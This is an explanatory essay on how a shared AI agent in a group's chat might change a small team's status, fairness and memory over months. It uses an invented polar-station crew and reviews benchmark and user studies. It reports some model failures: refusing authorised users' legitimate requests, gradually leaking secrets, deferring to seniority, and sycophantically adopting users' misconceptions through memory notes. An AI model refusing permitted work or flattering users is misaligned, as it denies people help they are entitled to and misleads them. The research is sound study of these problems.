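# How a single AI agent can change a small group over months

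## What a shared AI agent adds to a small group

A shared agent is one AI system that all the members of a group use and that stays with the group over time. It takes part in the group's existing chat, answers whoever writes to it and keeps notes on what it has read. Some agents also post unprompted. Several software companies added such agents to workplace chat in 2026. Apart from how well it does its tasks, an agent that has been in the conversation for months may affect who gets heard, what the group takes for granted, how members treat each other and who sides with whom.

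### What makes a group

A small group here means roughly three to twelve people who depend on one another and expect to keep doing so. Their dependence matters more than their number. *Publicly available AI is reshaping how teams work* (Manne, 2025) reports on an article by the organisational researchers Kate Bezrukova and Terri Griffith, who start from a classic definition of a team as people with complementary skills who share goals and are accountable to each other. They argue that public AI reopens this definition because researchers now have to ask who, or what, counts as a member.

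*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) takes four forms of dependence between team members from the psychology of teams. In pooled work, each person adds to the result without dealing with the others. In sequential work, one person must finish before the next can start. Reciprocal work goes back and forth between two people, and in intensive work everyone acts as a unit. The same scheme separates ad hoc teams, which form for one event and disband, from long-term ones. An agent that stays for months matters most to long-term groups that do intensive work at least some of the time.

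In this invented example, six people spend the winter at a remote polar station. Ruth leads it, Oskar keeps the generators running, Hana is the doctor, Pieter cooks and manages the stores, and Wen and Malik look after the scientific instruments. The last plane leaves in February and the next one lands in November. They have one chat for the whole station, with one shared AI agent in it. Because the example is invented, nothing that happens in it counts as evidence. Researchers would recognise the six as an isolated crew, a small group living and working for weeks or months in a place it cannot easily leave. Such places are usually called isolated, confined and extreme (ICE) environments.

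Four old terms from the study of groups cover most of what an agent might change at the station:

- A **norm** is a rule of conduct that members follow and expect others to follow. Nobody wakes the person who had the night watch unless something is on fire, and nobody ever wrote that down.
- A **status hierarchy** is the ranking, often unspoken, of whose contributions the group expects to be good. When a generator makes a strange noise, everyone looks at Oskar. By midwinter they may also look at him when the talk turns to food stocks, about which he knows no more than Malik does.
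- **Cohesion** is the pull that keeps members committed to the group and its task. It is part of why people still come to dinner in August.
- A **subgroup** is a set of members who deal mostly with each other rather than with the rest, as Wen and Malik do because they share a laboratory and a shift.

Groups develop all of these without any AI. A ranking can appear at a first meeting, but only after months of living together can you tell whether it becomes fixed, or whether two people who share a shift become a faction.

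### Claude Tag

On 23 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which places its model Claude in Slack, a workplace chat program organized into channels. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) calls the design "multiplayer", meaning that each channel has one Claude that works with everyone, and anyone can see its work and continue where a colleague left off. When a member types @Claude and a request, Claude breaks the task into stages, works through them with the tools an administrator has connected, and posts the result under the request.

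In an example from Anthropic's *How it works*, an employee asks Claude what is still open before a product launch. Four minutes later, a colleague replies in the same thread, without tagging Claude, and asks for the vendor quotes as well. Claude adds this request to the job it is already doing. Anyone in the channel can redirect a running task this way or stop it, and if someone stops it, Claude posts a line naming them. Access belongs to the channel rather than the person, so the newest recruit and the head of department reach the same tools and data through it.

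"One Claude" is less unified than it sounds, because each thread runs its own session in its own workspace. Anthropic notes that sessions do not share state directly. They do share an account, a set of permissions and the written notes that Claude keeps for the channel. Two members could therefore get different answers in two threads on the same morning, from what looks to both of them like a single colleague.

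Claude Tag can also be proactive, meaning that it speaks or acts without being asked. At launch this was an optional "ambient" setting, in which Claude flagged news and followed up on threads that had gone quiet. The largest change since then is in how Claude Tag decides when to act. Until August, a small classifier made that decision by looking at each new message by itself. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) describes a case the classifier missed, in which one engineer posts a theory about a bug and another posts relevant evidence, but neither asks for anything and neither message alone calls for a response. Anthropic removed the classifier, and Claude now weighs messages from across the channel together with its memory and standing instructions. It then replies in line, opens a thread and starts work, passes the message to a job already under way, or stays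 silent. Anthropic says Claude is now roughly 30% better at judging when to speak.

Anthropic tunes Claude's judgement about when to comment unprompted by grading its choices on how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person would be better suited to respond. To apply the last criterion, a system needs some estimate of who in the channel knows what, which comes close to a status hierarchy. Any member can turn off automatic replies for everyone in the channel.

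Where people can use Claude Tag has changed less. At the launch, The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* reported that versions for other platforms were due within weeks. In early December, Anthropic still offered it only in Slack, to business customers on its Team and Enterprise plans, according to the company's *Tag Claude in Slack*.

Comparable products exist. Microsoft (2026) describes agents that join the chats, channels and meetings of its Teams software as "digital teammates". UC Today's *Claude Tag Lands in Slack* lists rivals that work in Slack, including OpenAI's Workspace Agents and an agent from Perplexity, and the start-up Viktor sells AI co-workers for both Slack and Teams. Some agents in team chats are private rather than shared. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee* contrasts Claude Tag, which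 works in view of the channel, with Salesforce's Slackbot, at that time a private assistant for each user. The difference would be large for Ruth's crew of six, because a shared agent would give them something in common to watch, imitate and quarrel over, as well as the help each could get from a private assistant.

### Why it is not a seventh crew member

The station's agent differs from a human colleague in several ways, so not everything psychologists know about newcomers in teams applies to it.

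A person can hold one or perhaps two conversations at a time, but the agent can go through the drug inventory with Hana, read a fault log for Oskar and answer Wen in the same minute. When people queue for a human expert, everyone can see who gets attention, whereas the agent may have no visible queue. In Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?*, administrators can cap spending for each channel and Claude declines work that would exceed the cap, so one member's heavy use can still leave less for the rest. Talking to everyone at once may also change how information moves through the group. In what Hughes and Habli call a star structure, any member can speak directly to any other, which gives six people fifteen direct links. In a hub-and-wheel structure, messages pass through one central member. If Pieter gets used to asking the agent when the power will go off, because it answers faster than Oskar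 does, the station drifts from star towards hub without anyone having chosen that. This is an inference from the design, and confirming it would take months of message records.

The agent can also talk privately with each of the six on the same evening. A human confidant can do something similar, but at a small station people notice who spends an hour in whose room. Claude Tag separates private conversations from shared ones. A one-to-one conversation runs on the member's own account, and Anthropic keeps the notes from each such conversation separate. Cat Wu, a head of product at Anthropic, recommended to Nolan that people use direct messages for sensitive matters such as personnel data. Another company could build a shared agent with weaker separation or none. Even reliable separation leaves a social problem, because members cannot see what others discuss with the agent in private. If Hana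 believes that Oskar complains about her to the agent, and that this influences the agent's advice to Ruth, the belief can do damage even if the agent keeps the conversations separate.

A shared agent also adds a record of what people said. People forget, which can help a crew that has to share a kitchen until November, but Claude can read back through a channel's history and search the wider workspace. Editing a message doesn't hide the earlier wording, because Anthropic sends Claude a note with both versions, and a deleted reply stays in the transcript of the session that read it. An angry message that Malik posted in April and deleted ten minutes later may still exist in September.

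An agent can change overnight, whereas people change slowly and those around them usually have some idea why. Under Anthropic's rules, an owner can rewrite the standing instructions at any level, and members can rewrite those for their own channel. These instructions take priority over what Claude remembers about the channel. According to Anthropic's guidance for administrators, customers can also switch the underlying model. Existing threads keep the instructions they started with while new threads use the revised ones, so the agent can behave in both the old and new ways for a time. Suppose the office at home decides one Sunday that the station's agent should be briefer. On Monday, Wen gets a curt answer where she used to get a friendly one. If Pieter changed like that, she would ask him what was wrong and would probably get an answer.

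The last difference, and the hardest to define, is that the agent has no standing of its own to lose. Groups govern their members partly by giving and withdrawing respect. If Pieter repeats a confidence, the others stop telling him things, and he has to live with that all winter. The crew can correct the agent, ignore it or turn it off, and Anthropic can lose customers, but those are checks on a tool and its maker. They fall short of the mutual accountability in Bezrukova and Griffith's definition. This could help a group as easily as harm it. The agent could tell Ruth in front of everyone that her fuel estimate is wrong, which Malik, the youngest, might not dare to do. It could also repeat a hurtful summary of someone's work without losing standing. Which happens depends on the agent's training and instructions, and on what members ask of it.

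### How little long-term evidence there is

Field studies of the long-term dynamics of military teams go back to the 1950s and 1960s, according to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). No studies on that scale exist for groups that include an AI.

Hughes and Habli collected experiments described as studies of human-AI teams and found 53 papers, containing 54 studies, up to April 2025. In 34 of them, the "team" was one human and one AI. Only six had more than three humans. Many of the tasks were games, such as running a kitchen in *Overcooked* or scoring goals in *Rocket League*. The largest human group was six to eight people doing management coursework with an AI that answered their prompts, which is about the closest any of these studies comes to a shared agent.

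Many papers did not say how long a team was meant to last, so Hughes and Habli judged whether its task would belong to a lasting job in real life. By that rule, a person who sorts photographs of dog breeds with an AI's advice is in a long-term team, even if the experiment lasted only a few hours. Even so, in the two clusters of studies where three or more members worked as a unit, 12 of the 14 studies were classed as ad hoc. The search covered only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it missed some research on "human-agent" and "human-autonomy" teams. It also ended fourteen months before Claude Tag appeared.

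Education research includes some longer AI deployments but few studies of groups. *Where's the Structure?* (Prieto, Asensio-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 studies of people learning with AI, nearly all at universities. In most of them, students gave tasks or questions to an AI assistant. The AI joined a collaboration among people in only seven. One of those seven placed a chatbot in small-group discussions for a single 20-minute session, where it could point out that some students were saying little. Many of the studies that gave enough detail about their length also lasted a single session. Others ran for weeks or a semester, and one kept an AI in programming courses for two academic years, but the longer studies often included little close observation of what learners and AI did together.

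Prieto and colleagues also found almost no systems that learned from their users, although a few kept past exchanges and adapted later replies to them. Accumulated memory, meaning what an agent stores from past exchanges and uses in later ones, is therefore almost untested in this literature. The novelty effect is another reason for the longitudinal work they call for. Crew members who consult their agent about everything in March may be bored with it by June, or may have stopped noticing how often they ask, and a single session can't show which.

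Results from the short experiments also generalize poorly. Hughes and Habli warn that a lesson from one kind of human-AI team is unlikely to hold in another with different roles, leadership and communication. The evidence for most of what might happen to Ruth's crew between February and November therefore has to come from two incomplete bodies of work: short studies with an AI present and long studies of crews without one.

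## Whose requests the agent serves, and how well

The six people at the polar station all write to the same agent, but its responsiveness, meaning how often, how fast and how fully it answers, can gradually come to differ between them without anyone intending it. Because the agent has no visible queue, the crew might not notice until somebody complains.

### How service drifts apart

Some people ask the agent for help more often than others. Oskar has an ageing generator and writes to the agent twenty times a day, while Pieter writes twice a week, mostly about flour. Even if every request gets the same care, Oskar receives nearly all of the agent's work. Timing can also make the agent's help uneven. Under a spending cap like the one Anthropic offers, an agent that has worked all day for Oskar may have little of its budget left for Wen and Malik if they work nights.

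Writing style probably matters too. Hana's requests come with dates, quantities and a reason, while Malik types fragments in his second language. The model has only the text to work from, so he may need several attempts to get an answer as good as hers. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that when two users want incompatible things, a model may favor the more assertive wording or whichever role appears most often. They infer this from how developers train models and did not measure it.

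Favoring requests from people with authority is harder to call unintended, since Ruth runs the station and everyone expects some of her requests to come first. But a model may also defer to a job title when nobody has told it to.

The single-user assumption underlies all this. Developers mostly train chat models on conversations with one human. The usual format has one slot for standing instructions, one for the user and one for the assistant. None of the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested had a separate slot for each person, so the researchers had to put everyone's messages in the single user slot with names attached. Training on human preferences also usually reduces raters' judgements to one score per reply, which leaves no way to record that a reply was good for Ruth and bad for Malik.

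*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what goes wrong when an assistant built for one person deals with several. In homes, care settings and shared cars, assistants attributed one person's history to another and then tailored their answers to the wrong person. In a test of group travel planning, agents missed some travellers' preferences and produced plans that served some members better than others. The review lists 118 separate risks. The original studies supplied their own evidence for 94 of them, but researchers had built or tested remedies for only 32. Because Chen and colleagues left out studies that described no risk, their counts can't be used to estimate how often shared assistants fail.

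### How a small lead can grow

An early difference in service can also reinforce itself, and a simple model shows how strongly. Suppose Hana and Malik have each had one exchange with the agent. From then on, the agent serves one of them at a time, and each person's chance of being served next equals their share of all past exchanges.

The first new exchange is a coin toss. If Hana gets it, she has two of the three exchanges so far, so her chance of getting the next one is 2/3. The chance that she gets both is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Malik also has a 1/3 chance of getting both, which leaves 1/3 for one each. The same pattern holds for any number of new exchanges *n*: Hana is equally likely to have had 0, 1, 2 or any other number of them up to *n*. Any particular order in which she gets *k* of the *n* has probability

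$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}$$

and there are $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ such orders, so the total is 1/(*n* + 1) whatever *k* is.

Over a long winter, Hana's share of the agent's attention settles to a fixed value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She and Malik each have a one in four chance of ending with more than three quarters, so there is a one in two chance that one of them does, and nothing about either of them explains which. If the agent had chosen between them by tossing a fair coin every time, both shares would almost certainly have ended close to a half.

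Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. Most of the imbalance develops early, when one exchange still changes the shares a lot. If Hana and Malik had started with ten exchanges each, the chance of such a lopsided outcome would fall from 50% to about 2%. A crew might get some of that protection by giving everyone a few days of practice with the agent before winter.

Claude Tag does not choose people this way, since it answers whoever tags it. But the crew could produce a similar pattern themselves if people who get good answers come back and those who get poor ones ask a colleague instead. A proactive agent that used its notes to decide whom to help would have the most notes on people it had already helped, so it might keep favoring them. The experiments below last minutes, so they can't show whether such a loop develops in a real team.

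### A formula for serving several people

Yang and colleagues state the agent's task as a sum to maximise within limits:

$$w_1 U_1(a;\, C_1, p_1) + w_2 U_2(a;\, C_2, p_2) + \dots + w_N U_N(a;\, C_N, p_N)$$

The agent looks for the action $a$ in $\mathcal{A}$ that makes this sum largest, but it may choose only from $\mathcal{F}(C^{\text{share}}, \Pi)$. The symbols have these meanings:

- $a$ is what the agent does, such as sending a reply, using a tool or passing on information, and $\mathcal{A}$ is everything it could do.
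- $N$ is the number of users, and $i$ stands for each of them in turn.
- $U_i$ is the utility of user $i$: how well the action serves that person, counting the task, their privacy and their preferences.
- $C_i$ is the user's private context, meaning background and sensitive information that belongs to that user.
- $p_i$ is the user's level of authority.
- $w_i$ is the user's weight, a number of zero or more that somebody outside the agent sets.
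- $\Pi$ is the written policy, $C^{\text{share}}$ is the information that the policy lets users share with the agent, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of actions the policy allows.

The policy has two kinds of absolute rule. The agent may not satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a senior person's conflicting request, and it may not reveal private information to anyone the policy doesn't authorise.

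This hypothetical example leaves the rules aside to show how weights affect the agent's choice. Ruth wants a report tonight, and Malik wants help with a faulty sensor. If the agent does the whole report first, Ruth gets a utility of 0.9 and Malik gets 0.2. If it splits the evening, each gets 0.6. With equal weights of 1, splitting the evening gives the higher weighted total, 1.2 to 1.1. If Ruth's weight is 2 and Malik's is 1, doing the whole report first gives the higher total, 2.0 to 1.8.

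Equal weights do not guarantee equal service, however. An action that gives five people a utility of 1 and the sixth nothing scores 5, which beats an action that gives all six 0.8, for a total of 4.8. The formula also covers one decision at a time, so the sum is the same even if the sixth person is Pieter every week. In a working agent, the weights may be unwritten and exist only as tendencies of the model, in which case Ruth could not look them up.

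### How well models follow the rules

Yang and colleagues turned the formula into a benchmark, Muses-Bench, and ran 26 models on it. They set the weights and rules in advance, so the benchmark measures whether a model follows a stated policy, not whether the policy is fair.

The benchmark has three tasks. In one, several employees send instructions that may conflict, and the model must choose which to follow, based on each person's authority and the organisation's goal, and then carry them out. In another, the model guards confidential information, such as a salary database, while people with and without permission ask about it. In the third, the model schedules a meeting for people with different free hours. The scores below are out of 100 and cover the four models with the highest averages.

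| Model | Picking the right instructions | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving people with permission | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

Nearly every model carried out instructions less well when users disagreed. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 94.2 when the instructions were compatible and 86.8 when they clashed. Models also leaked more secrets as conversations went on. Claude-Sonnet-5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. For most models the decline was steepest in the first six rounds and then levelled off. Ten rounds is perhaps one busy afternoon at the station, which is too short to predict how much a model would leak by November.

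GPT-5.6-Sol kept almost every secret, partly by refusing people who were allowed to have the information. A follow-up test on four older models suggests that other users in the conversation can cause these refusals. When Yang and colleagues removed the other speakers, all four models served authorized users better, and GPT-5.2's score rose from 60.3 to 99.5. So if Malik spends an evening trying to talk the agent into showing him medical records, it may start refusing Hana, who keeps those records.

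Yang and colleagues also tested the same four models with job titles that contradicted the stated authority. They gave the most authority to the most junior title, often an intern, and told the model that authority followed responsibility for the task. Three models followed the instruction about as well as before. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 lost 6.7 points, which suggests that it partly relied on seniority. If Ruth put Malik in charge of the instrument schedule, an agent using a model like that might still favour what Ruth said about it.

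With the same people and constraints, scheduling success rose by 15 to 32 points when one organiser spoke for everybody. The size of the gain depended on the model and on how the others disclosed their free hours. A crew therefore has a practical reason to let one person speak for the group, though the other five would then depend on that person to pass on what they want.

All the users in these tests were simulated, so no real person was affected by the results. Human raters found a sample of 60 cases mostly plausible.

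### What unequal shares do between people

The best evidence for the effect on people comes from experiments in which a machine hands out turns or materials. In *Robot Assisted Tower Construction*, Jung, DiFranzo and colleagues (2018) asked 62 pairs to build the tallest tower they could from 20 wooden blocks. A robot arm passed out the blocks one at a time, and only the person who received a block could place it. In about half the pairs, each person got ten blocks. In the others, one person got 13 and the other got 7. The experimenters told everyone that the robot was watching, listening and choosing whoever could help most at that moment, but it actually followed a fixed sequence.

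Afterwards, participants rated how they felt about their relationship with their partner on a seven-point scale. Pairs with unequal shares were less satisfied, averaging 5.65 compared with 6.16 for pairs with equal shares, although the robot had not insulted anyone or taken a side. This is a fairly large difference for such a study. The heights of the towers did not differ reliably.

Money may explain part of this. Each pair split a bonus according to how many blocks each person had placed, so when pairs in the unequal condition filled in the survey, one person had just received $6 and the other $2. Jung and colleagues also averaged the two partners' ratings, so we can't tell from the result which of them was unhappy.

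In one recording, a woman holds out her open hand for the next block, and the robot places it in front of her partner instead. She presses her lips together and pulls back her hand. Her partner looks uncomfortable, then gives her an awkward smile, and she smiles back. The exchange takes 19 seconds. People also found reasons for the robot's choices. One participant believed the robot had given them many blocks because they handled the blocks gently.

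*The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior* (Claure, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger online study with 232 people. Pairs played a shared game of Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together, and an allocator decided who would place each shape. In some pairs each player got half the turns, while in others a random draw gave one player 90% and the other 10%. The researchers told some participants that the allocator was a person and others that it was an AI, though it was always an algorithm.

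Players rated how close they felt to their partner, from 1 (distant) to 7 (very close), by choosing among pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees. The average rating was 2.73 among players with 10% of the turns, 3.57 among those with half, and 3.47 among those with 90%. Players who got few turns therefore felt more distant from their partner, while favoured players felt about as close as those with equal turns. If that also happened at the station, Oskar might have no idea that Pieter had begun to resent him.

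Players with 10% of the turns also rated the distribution as less fair (2.81 out of 5) than players with equal turns (3.66) or 90% (3.84). Whether they thought a person or an AI was responsible made no measurable difference. The paper also reports an effect on how dominant people found their partner, but it describes the direction inconsistently, so the result doesn't support a reliable conclusion.

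The players were strangers who met for a game that could end after five minutes. People who share a kitchen all winter have more chances to repair a bad moment, but they can also accumulate many more of them.

### Judgements during the interaction

In most of this research, people give their opinion once, at the end. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024) instead asked 40 people for repeated ratings. Each participant played the shooting game *Space Invaders* against one robot while a second robot, Nao, helped the two sides. In one round, Nao divided its help equally. In another, it helped only one side during the first minute, and in a third, it did so during the second. Participants then watched a recording of each round and rated the fairness of Nao's help at the beginning, middle and end.

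When the one-sided help came first, ratings fell from 2.88 out of 5 to 1.92. Nao then helped both sides equally for a minute, but the rating rose only to 2.22, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. When the one-sided help came second, ratings fell from 3.28 to 1.82. When participants rated whole rounds afterward, they gave both unequal rounds about 1.6 and the equal round 3.48. During the rounds, people who had benefited did not rate Nao reliably higher than people who had lost out. A minute is a short time to regain trust, but the result gives some reason to expect a crew's opinion of its agent to lag behind any correction.

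The rival in this experiment was a robot, so the experiment shows nothing about relations between people. *The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot* (Claure, Narcomey and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the same experiment again and add a new one with 36 pairs of people. The two players in each pair did not compete, and neither had to sit out a turn. Each had a separate target score and could earn a $2 bonus, and a robot helped them according to a policy that it announced beforehand. Under the even-handed policies, the robot either alternated between the players or helped whoever was behind. Other policies favoured one player for 50 seconds of every minute.

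The game paused after each minute so players could rate its fairness. Under one-sided help, the average fairness rating rose from 3.05 to 3.17, then fell to 2.38 at the end, when players had also learned whether they had won the bonus. Under even-handed help, it was 3.93 after the first minute and 3.64 at the end. The drop was therefore partly a reaction to the outcome, so people can tolerate an arrangement until they see what they have lost by it.

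Players' expectations mattered too. Among those who had expected even-handed help, final ratings of the robot averaged 2.11 when the help was one-sided and 3.85 when it was not. Among those who had expected one-sided help, the difference was smaller and not reliable. A crew that shares one agent will probably expect it at first to treat everybody alike, which would make later disappointment worse. The study did not measure whether the pairs liked each other less.

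### Guaranteeing everyone a minimum

One remedy is to guarantee each person a minimum share. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that does this while learning who uses a resource best.

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler wants to find the best machine without wasting too many coins on the others. Here each teammate takes the place of a machine, and the payout is how well that person does with a turn. A standard method, called upper confidence bound, gives each person $i$ a score:

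$$\text{score}_i = \hat{\mu}_i + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n_i}}$$

In this formula, $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the person's average result so far, $n_i$ is the number of turns they have had, and $T$ is the total number of turns in the task. The next turn goes to whoever has the highest score. The square-root term is large for someone who has had few turns, so the algorithm tries everyone before settling on the strong performers. After that, weak performers rarely get a turn.

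Claure and colleagues added a minimum share $v$ by dividing the task into blocks of $1/v$ turns and reserving one turn in each block for each person. With two people and a minimum of a quarter, each block has four turns. One person gets the first, the other gets the third, and the remaining two go to whoever has the higher score. Each person therefore gets at least a quarter of the turns, apart from rounding. A second version assigns turns randomly and meets the minimum only on average.

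The cost is measured as regret, meaning how much better the team would have done if the best person had taken every turn. In the worst case, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of turns, so the loss per turn shrinks towards zero. But in the version with reserved turns, regret counts only the turns that the algorithm is free to assign. The average loss on each reserved turn doesn't shrink. Suppose Oskar succeeds with 80% of his turns and Wen with 60%. Over 1,000 turns, reserving a quarter for Wen means 50 fewer successes than if Oskar had taken those 250 turns, and reserving half means 100 fewer.

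That calculation assumes that people play equally well however many turns they get. The researchers tested the algorithm on an earlier version of the Tetris game, with 282 people and guaranteed minimums of 25%, 33% or 50% of the turns. Team scores did not differ reliably, and the median score was highest at 50%, when turns were equal. Weaker players trusted the system more with a 33% minimum than with 25%. They also seemed to score less per turn when they got fewer turns, but the researchers used the final results to decide who was "weak", which could have produced some of that pattern. The later study of 232 people avoids this problem because the researchers chose at random who got 10% of the turns. Those players again scored less per turn on average, although the scores varied widely. People who rarely get a turn may get worse or stop trying, which would make their small share of turns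 look justified.

A guaranteed minimum also helps even out Hana's and Malik's shares in the urn example. If the agent reserves a chance $v$ for each of them at every step and distributes only the rest by past share, their long-run shares always approach one half, however lopsided the start. Each time the number of exchanges grows tenfold, a lead shrinks on average by about two thirds if the minimum is 25% each, but by only about a fifth if it is 5%, which would hardly help over one winter.

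A minimum would have to work differently for a chat agent, because nobody can make Pieter ask for things. The station could reserve part of the spending cap for each person, or have the agent offer help to people who haven't used it lately, though neither is quite what the Tetris players got.

### When unequal service is deserved

Dividing the agent's help equally is wasteful if some people can do more with it or need it more urgently. At the station, one man, Oskar, keeps the heating on. When a generator fails in July, everyone, including Pieter, wants the agent to work for Oskar.

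A participant in the first Tetris study noticed that the better player was getting more turns and commented, "Which makes sense but was why it felt unfair." Earlier research, which Claure and colleagues review in the 232-person study, found that rewarding people in proportion to what they contribute tends to raise output, while equal division tends to go with solidarity and harmony. Proportional rewards can backfire when contributions are hard to tell apart or the work needs close cooperation, and both conditions are common at a polar station.

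The experiments offer little support for the claim that unequal shares are efficient. In the 232-person study, pairs with unequal turns scored higher, averaging 896 points against 548. But the paper's statistical table does not clearly support the reported significance of that difference, and the person with 90% of the turns got them by luck. In the study with guaranteed minimums, turns followed skill, but the teams gained nothing measurable.

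Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, studied an agent that assigns tasks to two people according to their skills and preferences. A measure of fairness that had satisfied outside observers fit the views of the people doing the work less well, so the researchers replaced it with one based on equity. Their results then suggested that people would find an agent that balanced equity with efficiency fairer than one that pursued efficiency alone. The two user studies had only six and seven participants, so these findings are preliminary.

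Unequal service may also be hard to defend on one ground at a time, because people's judgment of one kind of fairness can depend on another. In *Unfair! Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Robot Teams*, Chang, Trafton and colleagues showed 95 people an animation of a robot and two restaurant workers, Chris and Pat. They measured the robot's attention by taking the difference between the time it spent on the same task as each worker and dividing it by the sum of the two times, so 0 means an even split and 1 or −1 means one person got all of it. When asked whether the robot had divided its time fairly, viewers also considered whether Chris and Pat had been able to do the work they were best at. So Pieter's complaint that the agent is always busy with Oskar might partly be about who gets the interesting jobs.

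Work psychologists have studied the human version of this problem for decades. Leader-member exchange is the quality of the working relationship between a leader and one subordinate, and leader-member exchange differentiation is how much that quality varies within a group. Leaders have limited time, so they often give a few people more trust, information and interesting work, and keep more distance from the rest. Findings on how this variation affects group performance are mixed. Its effect on relations between colleagues seems to depend a lot on whether people think they are treated fairly in general.

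An agent resembles such a leader only in some respects. It can answer several people at once, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for neglecting someone, unless a spending cap applies. An employee neglected by a manager can confront the manager or blame favouritism, but a neglected user may instead take the agent's behaviour as an impartial judgment of their ability, as the participant with the gentle hands did with the robot's behaviour. That could affect the group's status hierarchy.

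Stating a rule is not enough to make people accept unequal service. The robot in the 2026 experiment announced its one-sided policy in advance and people still rated it lower, perhaps because the policy came with no good reason for favouring anyone. At the station, a rule that power and heating come first would have an obvious reason. Pieter could probably accept that rule, as long as the agent helped him just as quickly on the day the freezer failed.

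## What the agent remembers and repeats

Even an agent that helped all six people equally could remember some of them better than others. Its memory shapes what it tells everyone months later, so it matters whose account of an event went into its notes.

In early May, Oskar proposes turning off the laboratory heating at night to save fuel. Wen objects that her instruments drift in the cold. The six argue over dinner and agree on a two-week trial, with Wen checking the instruments every morning. Afterwards Oskar writes in the station chat, "Agreed: lab heating off at night to save fuel," and the agent saves a note that the crew has decided to turn it off. In August, Hana asks why the laboratory is so cold, and the agent replies that the crew decided this in May to save fuel. The reply leaves out the two-week limit and Wen's objection, though nobody has lied, and Hana can't tell that she is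 reading Oskar's version.

### From a remark to a note

A typical memory system works in three steps, which Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, write as

$$M = \text{Extract}(D), \qquad R(q) = \text{Retrieve}(q, M), \qquad y = G(q, R(q))$$

The system extracts notes from past conversations. When someone asks a question, it retrieves the notes that seem related, and the model writes an answer from the question and those notes. The answer can't contain anything the notes left out unless the agent goes back to the conversations.

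Claude Tag works much like this. According to Anthropic, members can tell Claude to remember something, and Claude also saves facts on its own while it works, such as decisions the channel has made. It can reread earlier sessions in the channel but can't search their full text, so the person asking has to name a time or a topic. Hana could do that only if she already suspected that something was missing.

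The agent does not hear conversations held in person, such as over dinner, so whoever writes one up largely decides what the agent knows about it. This favours people who like writing things down. People who mention the agent often may also have an advantage. Anthropic says Claude stops reading a channel's main messages once about 100 of them have arrived since it last posted there, and starts again when somebody mentions it. A long argument might therefore leave no trace in the agent's notes if nobody brings it to the agent's attention. Both effects are inferences from the design, and the experiments below do not test them on human teams.

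Speaking early in a thread may also make a message more likely to reach the agent. In July 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* stated that when someone mentioned Claude partway into a thread, it received at most 50 messages, counted from the start. It therefore always received the opening post but would miss an objection in the sixtieth reply. By October, Anthropic had removed the number and wrote only that Claude gets "a window of the thread's messages". It still advises restating anything critical in a long thread. The newer wording doesn't specify which part of the thread the window covers, so early messages may or may not still have an advantage.

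A preference for early remarks can greatly affect decisions, as an experiment with groups of AI agents shows. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) gave each agent some facts that every agent had and some that it alone had. The agents stated all their facts, a program cut the discussion down to a short memory, and a model made a decision from that memory alone. When the program kept facts in the order they came up, it saved 86% of the shared facts but only 26% of the private ones, because the first speaker had already stated all the shared facts. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, chose correctly in 22% of the tasks with this memory, compared with 88% when the memory kept the rarest facts first.

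But always saving the rare remark is not a solution. In those 65 tasks, the private facts happened to point to the right answer. Imel and colleagues built another 480 tasks that varied who held the useful facts and who held the misleading ones, and the rarest-first rule did no better on average than choosing at random. Accuracy depended on whether the memory preserved the balance of the evidence. One example concerns a supplier with a perfect record on electrical safety that was slow in emergencies, needing nine days to respond when customers called for urgent repairs. A memory that keeps only the safety record can lead to the wrong choice even though everything in it is true.

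### Losing the other side

Oskar's sentence reached the notes without Wen's reply to it, and commercial memory systems make a similar omission. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a simulated user states a plausible misconception to an AI assistant. They gave models either the full conversation or the notes that one of three memory systems had made from it, and then asked a related question. They were measuring sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. Here it is the share of questions that a model answered correctly with no history but changed to the user's wrong answer once it had some. These are the rates for GPT-5.2:

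| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes made by Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes made by MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes made by Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Most people agree on these moral dilemmas, so the model was not simply respecting a difference of opinion. Bensal and colleagues trace most of the increase to extraction, which tended to keep what the user had said and drop the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate for moral dilemmas was about the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). But the rate fell to 6.9% when simulated users admitted their mistake after criticism.

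If the same is true of notes about a group, Oskar could correct the record about the heating more easily than Wen. This is a guess, because these conversations were with an AI assistant rather than a colleague.

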